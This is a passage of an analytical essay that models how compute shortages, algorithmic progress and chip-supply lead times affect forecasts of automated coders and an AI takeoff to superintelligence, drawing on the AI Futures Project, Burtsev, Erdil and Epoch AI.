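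*E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*.

More experiments speed up progress, and past progress slows it down because researchers find the easiest improvements first. *A* can grow at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, so the logarithm of *A* must grow *λ* ÷ *β* times as fast as the logarithm of *E*. If *A* grows sixfold a year while *E* grows 2.5-fold, *λ* ÷ *β* is ln 6 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.96. When *E* grows only 1.6-fold, *A* grows 1.6^1.96 = 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 1.6 × 2.5 = 4-fold a year, and reaching the milestone takes about 5.9 years.

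The table adds two cases. In one, compute has a weight of 45 per cent in algorithmic progress, as in Greenblatt's formula, and research labour keeps growing as fast as compute used to. In the other, AI assistance doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so algorithms improve 36-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Years to milestone, hardware 2.5-fold | Years to milestone, hardware 1.6-fold | Delay |
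|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year whatever happens to hardware | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7 months |
| 45% dependent on compute | 3.0 | 4.3 | 16 months |
| Slows in proportion to hardware | 3.0 | 5.9 | almost 3 years |
| 36-fold a year whatever happens to hardware | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 months |

The first and last rows show that a given hardware slowdown causes a shorter delay when software improves faster. However, if algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiments, it could not stay at sixfold or reach 36-fold without more chips.

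A fall to 1.6-fold annual growth in compute would be far worse than any slowdown since 2022. Chips already deliver about 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year, so spending at constant prices would be growing by only 23 per cent a year. A milder case is that today's shortages are holding growth to 2.5-fold when it would otherwise be threefold. The milestone would then arrive two months late if algorithmic progress is unaffected and six months late if it slows in proportion. The delay would probably be shorter for the leading companies while they can still take compute from others.

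The evidence for full proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues observed that OpenAI's research compute and the length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by the time the tasks take people, both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. They compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at every size. Task length rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, though correcting for how the developers balanced model size against data removed part of this flattening.

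This comparison tests only how capability responds to training compute. It cannot show that algorithmic progress responds to experiments, the assumption that lengthens the delay from seven months to almost three years. Research staff and chips both grew steadily during those years, so their effects cannot be separated. Strict proportionality also does not fit easily with the record since 2023, when AI progress sped up while growth in sales of compute slowed. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to take months to adjust to a slowdown, so even in their model a milestone three years away would arrive slightly sooner than the 5.9 years in the table.

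OpenAI's own spending forecast shows growth in compute slowing from about 2028. Using that forecast, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies, because more of the remaining progress falls in the years when compute grows more slowly.

### Can software speed up on a fixed stock of chips?

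Better algorithms can let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the research workforce can grow without new hardware. Suppose a company's chips run 10,000 AI researchers, and doubling software efficiency lets them run 20,000. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 of the time. If it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months and the same ratio holds for each later one, ten doublings take 13 months in the first case and almost nine years in the second.

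In 2023 Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and Davidson thought human-level AI would multiply the research effort behind those gains more than tenfold.

The AI Futures Project's model focuses on the quality of AI researchers rather than their number. It tracks "research taste", meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments but can choose better ones. In the median case of the December 2025 version, if only taste improves, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 1.2 times as long as the last. Successive doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last. In most simulations, then, an accelerating takeoff needs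 more chips and better coding as well as better taste.

AI researcher Ege Erdil and others think that experiments and physical inputs will limit the pace of takeoff. On this view, ten times as many AI researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute range from strong substitutes to fixed proportions, so they don't rule this out. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures team replies that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments. Nobody has yet had that much research labour, so neither view has been tested directly.

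Training also takes time. A better method helps the AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it. When the AI Futures Project added this step in mid-2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasting model.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how this delay limits the pace. Suppose a small step in AI capability could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, but only half of that survives testing and training, and the same step makes the next one 2 per cent harder. Then

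*R* = 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

Improvements compound when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. An improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* in each development cycle, however many chips a company has. With six-month cycles and *R* = 1.5, the limit is 1.5² = 2.25-fold growth a year. More chips raise this limit only if they shorten the cycle or raise *R*, for example by letting more improvements get through testing.

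Running a superintelligent system might also take more hardware than exists. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, that physical compute grows 28 per cent a year, and that software alone would take about 12 years to make the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the world has eight times the compute that human-level AI needs when the software reaches that level, hardware causes no delay. With twice the compute needed, the step takes about 16 years. With only three-quarters, human-level AI arrives a year late and the step after it takes 18 years.

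These inputs are illustrations, and 28 per cent a year is far below recent growth. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a world that started with twice the compute it needed would reach the 100-fold level in 4.3 years, so hardware would not slow a 12-year transition. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, though, software makes the same step in about five months, and the wait for hardware would stretch that to more than four years.

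This argument depends on the hundredfold requirement, which is meant to already account for better algorithms. People who expect takeoff on a fixed stock of chips are in effect saying that better algorithms would bring that figure down to about 1.

### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's dates moved slightly earlier again in mid-2026. Its update combines three projections, based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 per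 cent chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

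An automated coder in 2028 and full automation in 2040 could both happen, because the forecasts concern different milestones. Forecasters disagree about the years in between. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, which would mean by about 2031 if Kokotajlo's date for the coder is right. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among generalist forecasters with strong records.

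### What supply can do in a takeoff of months

Memory's one-year supply elasticity is about 0.07, so doubling its price would increase supply by only about 5 per cent within a year. Chips also take about four months to make, so a surge of orders at the start of a six-month takeoff would produce few finished chips before the takeoff ended.

Better chip designs would help just as slowly. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and expects deliveries of 150 more over the year. An algorithm that doubles efficiency immediately gives it the equivalent of 200 units. A chip design that doubles the performance of every newly delivered chip leaves it with 100 units on the first day but raises its year-end total from 250 to 400. In practice the gain would come even later, because factories would first finish the chips already in production.

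Moving existing chips between uses is much faster than adding new ones. A company that spends half its compute on customers could switch that half to research and double its research compute within days. At 2.5-fold growth a year, adding enough new chips to do the same would take about nine months. The company would lose the revenue that pays for new chips, but it might accept that if it expected superintelligence within months. It could also rent capacity from others, as Anthropic did from xAI.

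Shortages in the years before a short takeoff would therefore matter more than shortages during it. If compute grows 1.6-fold a year for three years instead of 2.5-fold, the world ends up with about a quarter as much. If compute has a weight of 45 per cent in research, software progress then starts at 55 per cent of the speed it would otherwise have had. If AI running on those chips does all the research, software progress starts at about a quarter of that speed.

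Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated so much compute by the time the key advances arrived. Slow growth in supply would make that stock of compute smaller, but it would still grow every year until the advances came.

### Could AI build chips and power plants faster?

In a takeoff that lasted years, advanced AI might speed up the supply of its own hardware by designing better chips, running factories with less waste and planning construction. With enough robots, it could also do some of the building. Neither version of the AI Futures model includes this effect, and the team members adjust their forecasts for it by judgement. Lifland's model settings gave a 43 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised that to 60 per cent, largely because AI might automate chip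 research, chip production and the wider economy.

How much time AI could save depends on the stage. These are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025.

| What the company needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
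| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If AI halved all these times, a new chip factory would still take more than two years and a factory upgrade about one year. Upgraded factories could then supply chips for two years of a three-year takeoff but almost none during a one-year takeoff, though new data centres could open in time to use chips that companies had already ordered.

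Determined builders have already finished projects faster than usual without advanced AI. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. But xAI could buy chips and mobile turbines that other companies had already made, which would not be possible if everyone were trying to expand everything at once. Even the wartime aircraft industry, with government money and car plants to convert, needed four years to reach peak production. AI chip designers can take logic production lines from phone and PC makers, but there is no similar reserve of ASML's lithography machines.

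Faster planning would also do little to speed up human decisions. An AI that wrote a perfect application for Project Jupiter's gas pipeline would still have to wait for regulators to decide. Governments that saw a takeoff under way might hurry approvals for strategic reasons or slow them out of alarm. Epoch AI thinks it possible but very speculative that automation could speed up construction, and does not expect shorter lead times to prevent a slowdown in compute growth.

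Halstead adjusts the AI Futures model to reflect both arguments. To allow for AI speeding up hardware, Halstead caps the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts in almost every field at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations. To allow for steps that nobody can hurry, Halstead sets a minimum of six months for the same period in a quarter of the simulations. The cap shortens the slowest takeoffs, and the minimum lengthens the fastest.
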